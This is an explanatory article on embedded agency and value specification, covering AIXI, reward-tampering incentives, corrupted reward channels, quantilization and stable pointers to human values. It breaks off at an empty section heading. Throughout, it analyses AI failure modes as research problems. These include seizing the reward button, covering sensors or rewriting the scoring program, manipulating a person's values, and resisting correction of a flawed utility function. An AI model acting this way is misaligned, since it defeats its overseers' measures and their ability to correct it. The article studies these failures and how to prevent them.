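# Embedded agency and the problem of specifying and modelling human values

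## Agents that are part of the world they act on

An embedded agent is a physical part of the environment it models and acts on. People are embedded agents, and so is any AI system that runs on real hardware. Most mathematical theories of rational choice instead describe an agent that is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. Researchers in embedded agency study what happens to belief, choice and goals when the agent is part of its environment.

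Embedded agency matters for value specification, the practical task of stating what an AI system should pursue, either directly or through a procedure that determines it. The target is what the designers state. When the target refers to what people value, the task involves two embedded agents, the machine and the person, because both are part of the same physical world.

### Alexei, Emmy and AIXI

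*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the contrast with two cartoon figures. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can alter his brain.

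Emmy, a robot, is part of the world she is trying to change. She has no function that takes her actions as inputs and returns their outcomes, and her own choice is itself a fact about the world. She cannot store a detailed model of the whole world, because the world includes her. The parts she thinks with are the same kind of thing as the objects around her.

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic. The most fully worked-out dualistic agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner, that is, an agent that learns from numerical rewards. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines it by a single formula, which is easier to follow in two steps:

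$$W(x_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}) = \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\,a_{1:m}) = x_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \left[\,r_k + \dots + r_m\,\right] W(x_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m})$$

Here *k* is the current cycle and *m* is the last cycle of the agent's life. In each cycle the agent outputs an action *a*, then receives an observation *o* (such as a camera image) and a real-valued reward *r*. The letter *x* stands for the observation and reward together, and the subscript 1:*m* means the series from the first cycle to the last. The letter *q* stands for a program that might be the environment, ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, and *U* is a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program).

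The first line collects every program that would produce exactly a given series of observations and rewards in response to a given series of actions, and gives each one the weight 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>. A 10-bit program weighs 1/1024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so simple worlds count for more. AIXI learns by dropping programs that contradict the history so far. *W* is the sum of the weights, and in the second line the bracket multiplies it by the total reward from now to the end. The operators on the left cover the remaining cycles in order of time. There is a maximum for each of the agent's moves and a sum for each of the environment's, because the agent has to average over what it may see.

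Suppose that one cycle remains and that only two programs fit the history: a 3-bit program that gives a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right, and a 5-bit program that does the reverse. Going left scores 1/8 and going right scores 1/32, so AIXI goes left.

The expression *U*(*q*, *a*<sub>1:m</sub>) places AIXI outside the world it models. The program takes the agent's actions as inputs and computes only what the agent sees, so the model leaves out the process that chooses the actions. Nothing that happens in the program can alter the maximising steps or the bracketed sum of rewards. In this model, a falling rock can give AIXI a low reward but cannot damage it. AIXI also cannot appear in any of its own hypotheses, because each hypothesis is a computable world, while AIXI's calculation runs over all programs and no computer can finish it.

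The word "embedded" has changed meaning, which can confuse readers of the older papers. In 2012 Hutter described AIXI as "embedded in an arbitrary computable but unknown environment", meaning only that the agent and environment exchange signals. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the same agent a "Cartesian dualist", which is now the usual description.

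AIXI's goal is to maximize a sum of rewards. Decision theorists more often use a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. A utility function can score parts of the world that the agent never sees, whereas a reward is a signal the agent receives through an input channel.

### Four properties and four problem areas

Demski and Garrabrant list four properties that separate Emmy from Alexei. Embedded agents

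- lack well-defined input and output channels,
- are smaller than their environment,
- can reason about themselves and improve themselves,
- and consist of parts similar to the rest of the environment.

These features overlap. For example, an agent can improve itself because it has parts, and a world much larger than the agent may contain other copies of it, which makes its outputs hard to define precisely. Demski and Garrabrant use the list to divide the subject into four problem areas.

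The problem for decision theory is to define what it means for an embedded agent such as Emmy to choose. Picking the best action requires a function from actions to results, and she has none. Suppose she must take either a $5 or a $10 bill, and she knows her own program well enough to know she will take the $10. To work out the result of taking the $5 by ordinary conditional probability, she has to divide by the probability that she takes it, which is zero.

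An agent that reasons by formal proof can choose a $5 bill over a $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that takes the $5 if it can prove "taking 5 yields 5, and taking 10 yields 0". If it found such a proof, it would take the $5 and not the $10. The clause about the $10 would then be true by default, as is any "if" statement with a false condition. So a proof of the sentence would make the sentence true. By Löb's theorem, if this fact is itself provable, the sentence has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

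A world-model is an agent's internal representation of how the world is and how it changes. Research on embedded world-models concerns how to build a good one inside an agent far smaller than the world. Such an agent has logical uncertainty, meaning that it does not know everything that follows from its beliefs. It also needs models at several levels of detail, such as one that describes chairs and another that describes atoms. A world-model's ontology is the set of things and properties it treats as existing. An ontological crisis occurs when a goal refers to something that a better model leaves out.

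Robust delegation concerns an agent that hands its goals to something more capable, which may be a tool, a successor or its own later self. For an embedded agent, these cases are more alike than they seem, because its future self is another part of its environment. The weaker party cannot check everything the stronger one will do, and the stronger one has to serve someone who seems to it confused and easy to manipulate. Value learning, which means inferring from evidence what a person or group values so that a system can act on it, is part of this problem.

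Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping the parts of a single agent from working against each other. An agent that aims to save the world might start a subprocess whose only aim is to make money, and the subprocess might propose profitable plans that wreck the world. The problem is harder when nobody planned the subprocess. A search through a rich enough space of programs can find programs that pursue goals of their own.

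### What a learner loses when the true world is not on its list

Many standard guarantees for learning agents depend on realizability, the assumption that the true world is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Emmy cannot rely on this assumption because she cannot store even one complete hypothesis about a world that includes her.

Prediction survives the loss fairly well. Let π(*h*) be the probability that a Bayesian agent gives to hypothesis *h* before it sees anything, and *h*(*e*) the probability that *h* gives to a body of evidence *e*. The agent's own probability for *e* is a weighted sum over all its hypotheses, so it is at least π(*h*) · *h*(*e*). Taking logarithms gives

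$$-\log P(e) \;\le\; -\log h(e) + \log \frac{1}{\pi(h)}$$

where the left side measures how badly the evidence surprised the agent. If *h* started at 1/1024, the agent falls behind *h* by at most ten bits over the whole run of evidence, however long the run is. Nobody has to assume that *h* is true, or that any hypothesis on the list is.

Demski and Garrabrant warn that without realizability, an agent's beliefs can oscillate forever, its probabilities can be badly calibrated, its estimates of averages can be arbitrarily wrong, and it may misidentify what causes what. The oscillation occurs, for example, if an agent watches repeated tosses of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that heads comes up one time in three or two times in three. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis and each tail halves them. The odds therefore wander at random, and the agent swings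 between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other for as long as the tosses continue.

The last item on Demski and Garrabrant's list, that estimates of latent variables may be bad, matters most for the subject of values. A latent variable is a quantity in a world-model that the agent infers rather than observes, such as another person's happiness or values. The remaining guarantee covers only observations. A system could therefore predict what someone says and does almost as well as its best hypothesis does, with no mathematical guarantee that its estimate of what that person wants is accurate.

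Researchers have tried to move AIXI inside its world. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) has the environment carry out all the agent's computations, and *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) similarly treats the environment as a universal computer that simulates the agent. Demski and Garrabrant object that Orseau and Ring still measure intelligence from the standpoint of an idealised designer who picks the agent from outside. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions makes a useful theory.

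Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct fix, treating the agent's actions as coming from the same kind of process as its observations and predicting both together. They prove that this can fail even in a world where each signal the agent receives repeats its last action. For some sequences of actions, the predictor's confidence in this rule never becomes reliably high. This is a worst-case result, since an adversary picks the actions in the proof and a working agent might never take them. After a standard rescaling that makes the probabilities add up to one, the predictor does learn any deterministic environment.

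They have a higher opinion of a version of AIXI from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. That version puts the agent and the worlds it considers on the same level of computability, which removes the objection that AIXI is computationally more powerful than its environment. It still needs unlimited computing power, so it doesn't solve the problem of how an agent can model a world larger than itself.

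### Where the programme came from

The subject also took its present shape at MIRI. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how to formalise the task of an agent "embedded within and computed by" its environment, and how to score such an agent on goals like making diamond when its world-model may contain nothing labelled "diamond". Six supporting papers accompanied the agenda, including one on realistic world-models and one on value learning. The agenda was first published under a different title. According to a later note on its announcement, *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI renamed it to distinguish it from a second agenda it was starting, on machine learning. The whole line of work is now called "agent foundations".

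According to MIRI's *Embedded Agency* page, Alexei and Emmy first appeared in 2018 in a sequence of hand-drawn posts, which Demski and Garrabrant expanded in August 2020. They describe their four areas as largely a rearrangement of the earlier problems, with a different motive. They present embedded agency as a puzzle about what agency is, and expect the benefits for AI safety to be indirect. Whether alignment needs the theory at all is disputed.

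### The machine's goal and the person's values

AIXI's goal is an expression in a formula, which nothing can change. A real machine stores its goal in memory and receives information about its performance through sensors and wires. Its actions can alter the stored goal, the sensors and the wires.

Optimisation in the physical world can find solutions that nobody anticipated. Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm (a search that breeds and selects designs) to design an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks of the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. It would never have found that solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant.

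A machine that is part of the world can also act on whatever defines its goal. If the designers reward it by pressing a button, it can get more reward by seizing the button than by doing the work, a failure known as wireheading. If they tell it to satisfy whatever a certain person wants, it may find that changing what the person wants is easier than changing the world to satisfy them. Demski and Garrabrant argue that whatever the designers treat as the repository of value becomes something for the machine to hack. They call for a stable pointer to values. A pointer to values is an indirect reference to what someone values, used when nobody can write the values out. If it were stable, the machine would have no reason to tamper with what it points to.

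Humans are also part of the world that an AI acts on. In *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that many, and arguably most, of the problems in building robust pointers to human values are the general problems of embedded agents. His first example is an AI that tries to infer what its operator wants from keyboard input. The AI might take control of the keyboard, or a cat might walk across it. A filter that removes the cat's input might also remove something unusual but important that the operator typed.

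Wentworth says that nothing in the world corresponds exactly to the person's output channel. Making the AI uncertain about where the channel is does not help, because none of the candidates it considers would be right. This is another failure of realizability, on a smaller scale. He pairs eight further cases with problems from the theory.

| Human case | What makes it hard to say what the person wants | Embedded agency problem |
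|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | The typing may come from a cat, or from the AI | No well-defined output channel |
| Modified humans | Drugs, or outright replacement, may leave a "human" that still passes an image recogniser | No boundary between agent and world |
| Off-equilibrium choices | People act on threats that nobody carries out, and enjoy a meal more or less depending on what else was on offer | Counterfactuals |
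| Drinking | People sometimes drink in order to lower their inhibitions, so ignoring drunk choices may override a sober one | Self-modification and robust delegation |
| Value drift | A commitment binds someone who no longer wants what it was for | Failure to pass goals on intact to a later self |
| Akrasia (acting against one's own judgement) | Stated and revealed preferences differ, and no one part of the person obviously holds the true ones | Subsystem alignment |
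| Preferences over quantum fields | People value high-level things, while the world consists of fields | Multi-level world-models and ontological crises |
| Unrealized implications | One new argument can reverse a political position in half an hour | Logical non-omniscience |
| Socially strategic self-modification | The easiest way to deceive others is to deceive oneself, so people sincerely take on the values around them | Coordination between agents who can partly read each other, plus self-modification |

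Wentworth wants to treat the common cause of these problems, because he expects that solving them one at a time would produce a tangle of patches. The same trouble can arise even if a system is not learning values, as noted in the discussion under the essay. A system that left every value judgement to a human in the loop would still have to identify that human and distinguish their input from that of a cat walking on the keyboard.

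Some of the pairings are weaker than others. One reader commented on *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* that unrealized implications come from being finite and have little to do with being embedded. An infinite agent might be part of its universe and still know everything that follows from its beliefs. A reasoner outside its environment can also fail to see what follows from its beliefs. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, a reasoner looking at a box from outside knows exactly which elaborate contraption is in it, but still cannot tell which chute the ball will come out of.

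Demski and Garrabrant partly answer this objection by arguing that an agent contained in the world must be smaller than the world. That is true if the world is finite, so embedding does bring limits. But an agent can have those limits without being embedded, and the objection succeeds for the half-hour change of mind. A theory of bounded reasoning would help there, unlike a theory of blurred boundaries.

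The objection also applies to part of the quantum-fields case. People think in terms of chairs largely because they lack the capacity to think in terms of fields, and an agent outside the world could also discover that its ontology was wrong. The objection does not apply to drinking, akrasia or the modified human, since unlimited computing power would not, for example, stop a drug from acting on a brain.

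The same reader proposed amending the point about the keyboard to say that nobody can set up a tamper-proof channel, where every input must have come from the person, although anyone can set up an ordinary one. That accounts for the cat and for the AI that takes over the keys. It doesn't address Wentworth's other complaint, because even a perfectly guarded keyboard would carry only the part of what the operator wants that she manages to type.

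## Aiming an agent at the world instead of at its reward signal

A designer can state an agent's goal in terms of a signal the agent receives, the record of what it has done and seen, or the state of the world. In ordinary operation, these goals agree. For example, a robot that cleans a room well also gets a good reading from its dirt sensor and a high reward. The goals diverge when the agent can interfere with the sensor or the program that computes the reward, as an embedded agent may be able to do.

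The goal of a reward maximiser such as AIXI mentions only rewards, not rooms or dirt.

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) proposed another kind of agent, the observation-utility maximiser. Its utility function *U* assigns a number to an interaction history, the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations. *U* is part of the agent's own rule for comparing plans, so the agent doesn't need a reward signal from outside.

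Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, moved the goal further from the senses. His agent first infers a model of its environment from its history, then computes utility from the states of that model, including states it cannot observe:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

Here *h* is the history, *q*<sub>0</sub> is the model that best explains it, and *z* is one possible series of hidden states in that model. The agent scores each *z* and weights the score by the probability of *z* given *h*. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs. He cannot see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges them reasonably happy. He is judging his mental model of the dogs, which he built from observations.

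### Why a reward maximiser seizes the source

Programmers who reward AIXI by pressing a button give it a reason to seize the button. Demski and Garrabrant add that the programmers may not foresee this, since the system may behave as intended during training and take control after deployment. The programmers could instead have a sealed box inside the machine issue the rewards, and even make the box intelligent enough to punish tampering, but the agent would still gain by getting around it.

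The motive to break the box disappears if the agent judges a plan by feeding the plan's predicted outcome into the box as it is now, rather than by predicting what the box will output afterward. A plan to break the box then gets the score that the intact box gives to a world with a broken box and no work done. Dewey's agent compares plans in this way.

The argument applies to agents that choose actions by the reward they predict each action will bring. A program trained with rewards may choose actions in some other way, in which case the argument does not apply to it.

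The word "wireheading" comes from experiments in which rats neglected to eat so they could activate a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains. Hibbard reports that Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau formalized the idea in 2011. Their agent can attach a "delusion box" to its senses, a program that replaces each observation with one the agent chooses. Let *p* be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and let *r* be the average reward it can earn without using the box in a world that has one, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least *p*, and leaving it alone is worth at most *rp* + (1 − *p*). If *r* is 0.8, the agent uses the box once *p* passes 5/6, and it can bring *p* arbitrarily close to 1 by exploring.

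Ring and Orseau make a related argument about agents whose goals are defined purely by what they observe. Such an agent can choose to deceive itself even if it has its own utility function and receives no reward signal.

### The dirty room and the covered sensor

Suppose a cleaning robot has a sensor that rates the room from 0 to 10 and a scoring program that turns the rating into a reward. The robot can choose from three plans.

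| Plan | Reward received | Sensor reading | True value of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Cover the sensor | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Rewrite the scoring program | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A reward maximiser covers the sensor or rewrites the program. It has no preference between the two, and both beat cleaning.

An observation-utility maximiser's behaviour depends on its *U*. If *U* returns the sensor reading, the robot covers the sensor, although it has no reason to touch the scoring program. A history also contains the robot's actions, so the designers can get the robot to clean by writing a *U* that gives 0 to any history in which it covers the sensor. This works only for the tricks the designers thought of, and there are many ways to blind a sensor.

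A robot with a model-based utility function cleans because its model predicts that the room will stay dirty if it covers the sensor. If the robot instead gives probability *p* to the hypothesis that a covered sensor still gives accurate readings, covering is worth 10*p* to it, which exceeds 8 when *p* is above 0.8. The robot also needs the word "clean" in its instructions to match the right part of its model. If the word matches the variable for the sensor reading, the robot covers the sensor.

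Hibbard proved a result of this kind for a very small world. Three on/off variables run through a repeating cycle, with a 1% chance of a disruption at each step. The agent observes two of them, scores 1 whenever its guess matches the third, and can overwrite its observations. Doing so would stop it noticing disruptions and make its guesses worse, so it leaves its observations alone.

The proof takes the learned model as given, and the agent's only motive for honesty is that it needs information. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent that has learned the model no longer needs to observe. He argues from examples and does not prove his claim for any broad class of agents.

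*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats covering the sensor and rewriting the program as separate problems. It analyses both with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of a decision problem. The nodes stand for the agent's decisions, facts about the world, and what the agent maximises, and the arrows show what affects what. An agent can have an instrumental reason to change a fact if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that fact, to the quantity it maximises.

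In the robot's diagram, three paths lead from its action to its reward. The path the designers want goes through the state of the room. Another goes through the scoring program, which corresponds to what Everitt and colleagues call reward function (RF) tampering. The last goes to the sensor reading without passing through the room, which they call RF-input tampering.

Scoring every plan with the current reward function removes the robot's incentive to tamper with the scoring program. The robot can still rewrite the program, but its present program would give that plan a low score because the room would still be dirty. The robot still has an incentive to tamper with the sensor, because the present program would give a false reading of 10 the top score. To remove that incentive, the designers have to replace the reading with an estimate of the room's actual state, as Hibbard does. Everitt and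 colleagues conclude that their design principles can together prevent both types of tampering from being instrumental goals.

The same fix can make mistakes harder to correct. Suppose the designers forgot to penalise broken vases and want to install a better scoring program. The robot's current program scores a future robot that works slowly around vases lower than one that cleans fast, so a robot that foresees the change has a reason to prevent it. Hibbard proves, under what he calls usual assumptions, that agents able to modify their own utility functions will choose not to, which is reassuring only if those functions are right.

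### Learning the goal from evidence

Designers who cannot write *U* down could let the agent infer it. Dewey's value learner considers many candidate utility functions and chooses its action by

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<k}, a_k) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

where *h*<sub><*k*</sub> is the history so far and *h* is a complete history that might follow. The agent predicts how likely each complete history is if it takes the action. It then scores that history with every candidate *U*, weighted by how probable *U* would be in the light of everything in that history.

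The essay *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the rule with a drone that brings someone a sandwich. The right utility function depends on whether the person is at home or at work. Suppose the drone assigns equal probability to each, a correct delivery is worth 1, and phoning to ask subtracts 0.1. If the drone flies straight to the office, half the weight falls on a utility function that gives the delivery 0, so the plan scores 0.5. If it calls first, every complete history contains the answer, so all the weight falls on the matching utility function and the plan scores 0.9. The drone therefore calls, although nobody programmed it to ask questions.

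The formula uses the weights that will hold at the end of the history, and the agent's actions help determine that history. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when this gives some types of agent a reason to influence which values they learn.

Demski and Garrabrant write that the wireheading problem "vanishes" with the move to observation-utility agents. But a result in Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, suggests that part of it returns when the agent has to learn what is valuable from signals that may be faulty.

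Their model is a world of finitely many states. Each state *s* has a true reward between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees, and a corruption function *C*<sub>s</sub> that turns the true reward into the observed one:

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

If a robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, *C*<sub>s</sub> returns 1 there whatever the true reward is. The model also covers a racing game in which a trained agent circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and lost every race. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows which world it is in.

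Their impossibility theorem shows that if the true rewards and the corruption can take any form, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which a true reward of *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same signals. The agent must therefore behave the same way in both, so if its true reward averages 0.9 per step in one, it averages 0.1 in the other. The robot may suspect that the reward in the shower is false and bake cakes instead, but it can't rule out that the reward for cakes is the false one.

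This theorem is unsurprising, because it assumes no connection between the reward the agent sees and the true reward. A second theorem assumes some connection, in that at most *q* states are corrupt and the designers may have ensured that some others are safe. It also assumes that the agent can never get trapped, can stay wherever it likes, and has plenty of states with high true reward to find.

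Even so, regret is nearly the worst possible in some classes of worlds that meet these conditions. With 100 risky states, the average loss is 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. That holds both for an agent that maximises observed reward and for one that maximises expected true reward and treats the signal only as evidence.

The reason is that each state is the only source of evidence about itself. After visiting every state, the agent settles on the one that looks best. But another world in the class produces the same observations with just two corrupt states: the chosen state, which is nearly worthless, and the best state, which displays a low reward. This is a worst case, and the agent may do better in a typical world. Still, an agent that aims at true value can end up in the same corrupt state as one that aims at the signal.

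With decoupled feedback, an agent in one state can receive a report on the reward of another. Suppose there are two states with rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. An ordinary learner observes 0 in the first and 1 in the second. It can rule out only (1, 0) as the true pair of rewards, since that would require both states to be corrupt. A decoupled learner receives a report on both states from each state. If both reports are (0, 1), that must be the true pair, because any other would require both states to be corrupt.

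Everitt and colleagues show more generally that the agent can learn every true reward in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2*q* states. Its average regret then falls to zero over time. With *q* = 2, five reports suffice, because at most two can be wrong and the other three agree.

Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot meet the condition if any corruption is possible. The condition is realistic for a system that learns from stories, which it can hear in many places, or from careful human evaluations in the laboratory. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's reward function from their actions, falls in between because it mostly yields information about states that the person could soon reach. Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which the system misperceives the person's actions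 in one state, concludes that the person likes that state, and stays there. They add that fooling this kind of system took a more elaborate set-up than fooling an ordinary reward learner.

Whether the majority vote works depends on where the errors come from. A faulty sensor garbles whatever the agent observes from one place, so observations from other places can correct it. If every human evaluator makes the same mistake about the same state, all the reports will be wrong in the same way, and the vote can't correct them. Everitt and colleagues say that irrational behaviour and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions.

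### Goodhart's law and quantilization

A measure that usually tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it when someone optimises the measure, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Demski and Garrabrant list four forms, from a 2018 paper by Manheim and Garrabrant. In the regressional form, the measure is the goal plus noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for luck. For example, a basketball team chosen by height alone will play worse than the general trend suggests. In the extremal form, strong optimisation leads to unusual cases where the old correlation no longer holds. In the causal form, the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing the measure does not change the goal, as when someone carries an umbrella to make it rain. In the adversarial form, another agent manipulates the measure on purpose. Roughly, the regressional form appears at the lowest levels of optimisation,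 followed by the causal, the extremal and then the adversarial, so a measure that works under weak optimisation may still fail under stronger optimisation.

Quantilization, a proposal by Jessica Taylor, limits how hard the agent optimises. The designers supply a trusted probability distribution over actions, meaning that the measure overrates an action drawn from it by at most *c* on average. The agent ranks actions by the measure, keeps the top fraction *f* of the distribution and picks from that at random. Even if all the overrating falls on the actions it keeps, the expected overrating of its choice is at most *c*/*f*.

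Suppose the cleaning robot has 1,000 equally likely plans. Two of them cover the sensor, so the measure rates them 10 when they are worth 0. It rates all the others correctly, so the average overrating is 20/1,000, or 0.02. A maximiser picks one of the two bad plans and achieves nothing. A quantilizer with *f* = 1% picks at random from the top ten plans. The bound on its expected overrating is 0.02/0.01 = 2, and it reaches that bound because two of the ten plans are overrated by 10 each. If the other eight are worth 8 each, the expected true value is 6.4. With *f* = 10% the expected overrating falls to 0.2, but the robot now picks from the top 100 plans, and many of the 98 correctly rated ones may clean less well.

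Everitt and colleagues derive a similar guarantee for corrupted rewards, under the same favourable conditions that defeated the other agents. Their quantilizing agent visits every state, then settles in one chosen at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. With the best threshold, its average regret is at most

$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

where |*S*| is the number of states. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the loss is about 0.06 per step.

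Other kinds of randomness help less. If one action leads to an uncorrupted state and hundreds lead to a corrupt one, an agent that sometimes acts at random will usually end up in the corrupt one. The quantilizer does better because it picks randomly among states rather than actions. Everitt and colleagues also define a version for worlds where the agent cannot stay in one state, but they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

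Demski and Garrabrant object that nobody has said where the trusted distribution comes from or how to estimate *c*. Lowering *f* will seem to improve performance while increasing the risk, possibly until the system suddenly fails. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to build successors that quantilize. The method can reduce the damage from a flawed measure, but only if the designers already know how rare the flaws are among ordinary actions.

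### Other utility functions for AIXI

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace AIXI's sum of rewards with a utility function over interaction histories. One of their reasons is that AI alignment may call for a utility function that the user can specify.

Replacing the sum of rewards with a general utility function raises a technical problem that affects the agent's behaviour. AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and some of them stop producing output partway through. No algorithm can identify and remove all of these, so the agent assigns some probability to histories that break off. Under a sum of rewards, such a history adds no reward after it ends, but a general utility function needs another rule for valuing it.

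On one reading, the missing probability is a chance of death, so the designers have to specify what a life that ends early is worth. If death counts as zero, an agent whose rewards are all negative does best to end its life at once. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on such suicidal agents.

They find it equally natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. They then compute expected utility with a Choquet integral, a tool from the theory of imprecise probability, which here amounts to assuming the worst continuation. Suppose an agent gives 60% to a future worth 8 and its hypotheses predict nothing for the other 40%. The plan scores 6.8 if the 40% is treated as a chance of early death, which the designers value at 5, and 4.8 if the agent assumes the worst continuation, worth 0.

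Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists for any continuous utility function (roughly, one where differences in the very distant future matter very little). The Choquet version is slightly easier to compute, in the abstract sense of what a computer with unlimited resources could approximate. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches any real chance of death.

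The new agent is still dualistic. Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter study in their paper on embeddedness failures, predicts its actions and observations together, but it still uses rewards. It gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted its own actions well, so it treats its actions as evidence about which world it is in. It can therefore make the umbrella mistake of doing something because good outcomes usually accompany it.

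*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses joint AIXI to illustrate what goes wrong, as Wyeth and Hutter intended, and adds that joint AIXI is probably not one of the processes it can consider as hypotheses. A related design, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, but assumes that an optimal policy is among those it considers. Neither 2025 paper combines a general utility function with an agent inside its world.

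### Where the utility function comes from

None of these designs supplies the information about value that it needs. Wyeth and Hutter take the utility function as given. Dewey's formula requires people to write the term *P*(*U* | *h*), a rule for what each possible history shows about the right utility function.

Hibbard proposes that the agent first learn a model of the world, then match it against specifications supplied by the designers, such as descriptions, images or recordings. His example is a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to find John Smith and his health in a model that the designers had not seen when they wrote the specifications. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that match. He assumes that suitable matching algorithms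 exist but does not describe them.

A wrong match is worse than no match. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a system which identifies humans with only decent statistical accuracy could end up wireheading again. Suppose the cleaning robot has to satisfy the room's owner and recognises her satisfaction by her smile. It could tape a photograph of her smiling in front of its camera, which would have the same effect as covering its dirt sensor. A better recogniser would reject the photograph, but the robot might still find it easier to lower her standards than to clean the room.

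## When learning a person's values can change them

A system may correctly treat a person as the source of value and still have a reason to change what that person values. Demski and Garrabrant call this the human manipulation problem. Their example is a drug that makes people care only about taking it. An observation-utility agent that aims to satisfy people's preferences might hand out the drug, because people who have taken it are easier to satisfy.

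The problem depends on whether the agent's goal refers to what the person wanted before the agent acted or to what they want afterwards. Checking that people report their wishes honestly would not solve it, since someone who has taken the drug really does want more of it.

Suppose the cleaning robot is unsure what the room's owner wants. It gives probability 0.7 to goal A, a room free of germs, and 0.3 to goal B, a room that looks tidy. It can achieve 5 units of A or 10 units of B, and working on one goal doesn't advance the other. If it asks her first and she answers truthfully, it expects to achieve 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.5 units of her goal.

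The robot could instead talk her into caring only about tidiness, hear her report B, and tidy up. If her report defines the goal, this plan is worth 10 and beats asking. If the goal is whatever she wanted before the conversation, the plan is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, because there is a 70% chance that she wanted A. That is less than the 3.5 the robot would expect from disinfecting the room without asking.

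### Demski's search for a stable pointer

A stable pointer to values would remove the robot's reason to change the owner. Abram Demski introduced the idea in a 2017 post and developed it in two more. He changes how the system gets its feedback and looks at which failures remain.

Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* summarises the three designs compared in the first post. A standard reinforcement learner has a motive to seize its reward, which Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading. Observation-utility agents avoid this problem. But if such an agent's utility function measures how much a human likes the plan, the agent can usually manipulate the human, which he calls the hard problem.

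The remaining design, an approval-directed agent, chooses each action by how much its owner would approve of it. It doesn't plan to maximise approval over time, so it gains nothing from lowering her standards to make later approval easier to get. It would do so only if she would approve of the manipulation itself. This design depends on an accurate model of her approval, and it may be less capable than systems that plan ahead.

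The second post applies the same approach to goals about the outside world. Suppose designers want a system to build bridges, and train a classifier to recognise successful bridge-building from camera images. The system could fool the classifier by playing a video of a bridge in front of its camera. Negative training examples would rule out only the tricks the designers foresaw.

They could instead apply the classifier to the system's model of the physical world, as Hibbard does with utility. The system would then reject the video because no bridge exists in its model. However, humans labelled the training examples, so the system might learn that "building a bridge" means "a situation that humans labelled as bridge-building". This hypothesis fits the data at least as well as the intended one. No negative example can rule it out, because the same situation would have to be labelled both as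 bridge-building and as not bridge-building.

As a remedy, Demski suggests having humans judge the hypotheses themselves, for example by classifying bridges in imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything. The two hypotheses give different answers there. But the system would have to describe its hypotheses in terms people understand, which he regards as a large problem of its own.

His third attempt, recursive quantilization, responds to the objection that nobody knows where a quantilizer's trusted distribution would come from. The system learns the distribution from human feedback, and it quantilizes that search too, since a hard search could find a distribution that merely looks safe. The inner search then needs its own trusted distribution, and so on. Demski proposed learning a single distribution for all the levels, starting from a system that barely optimises and mostly asks questions.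 He called the idea fairly hopeless. His main worry was that people would struggle to give useful feedback even a little way up the levels, because they would have to judge distributions over plans, then distributions over those distributions.

Demski later proposed in *Learning Normativity* that a system learn correct behaviour instead of values. By correct behaviour he means the sort of thing people express with "should". He argues that norms come out of complex negotiation between people, so they need not maximise any set of values.

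### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

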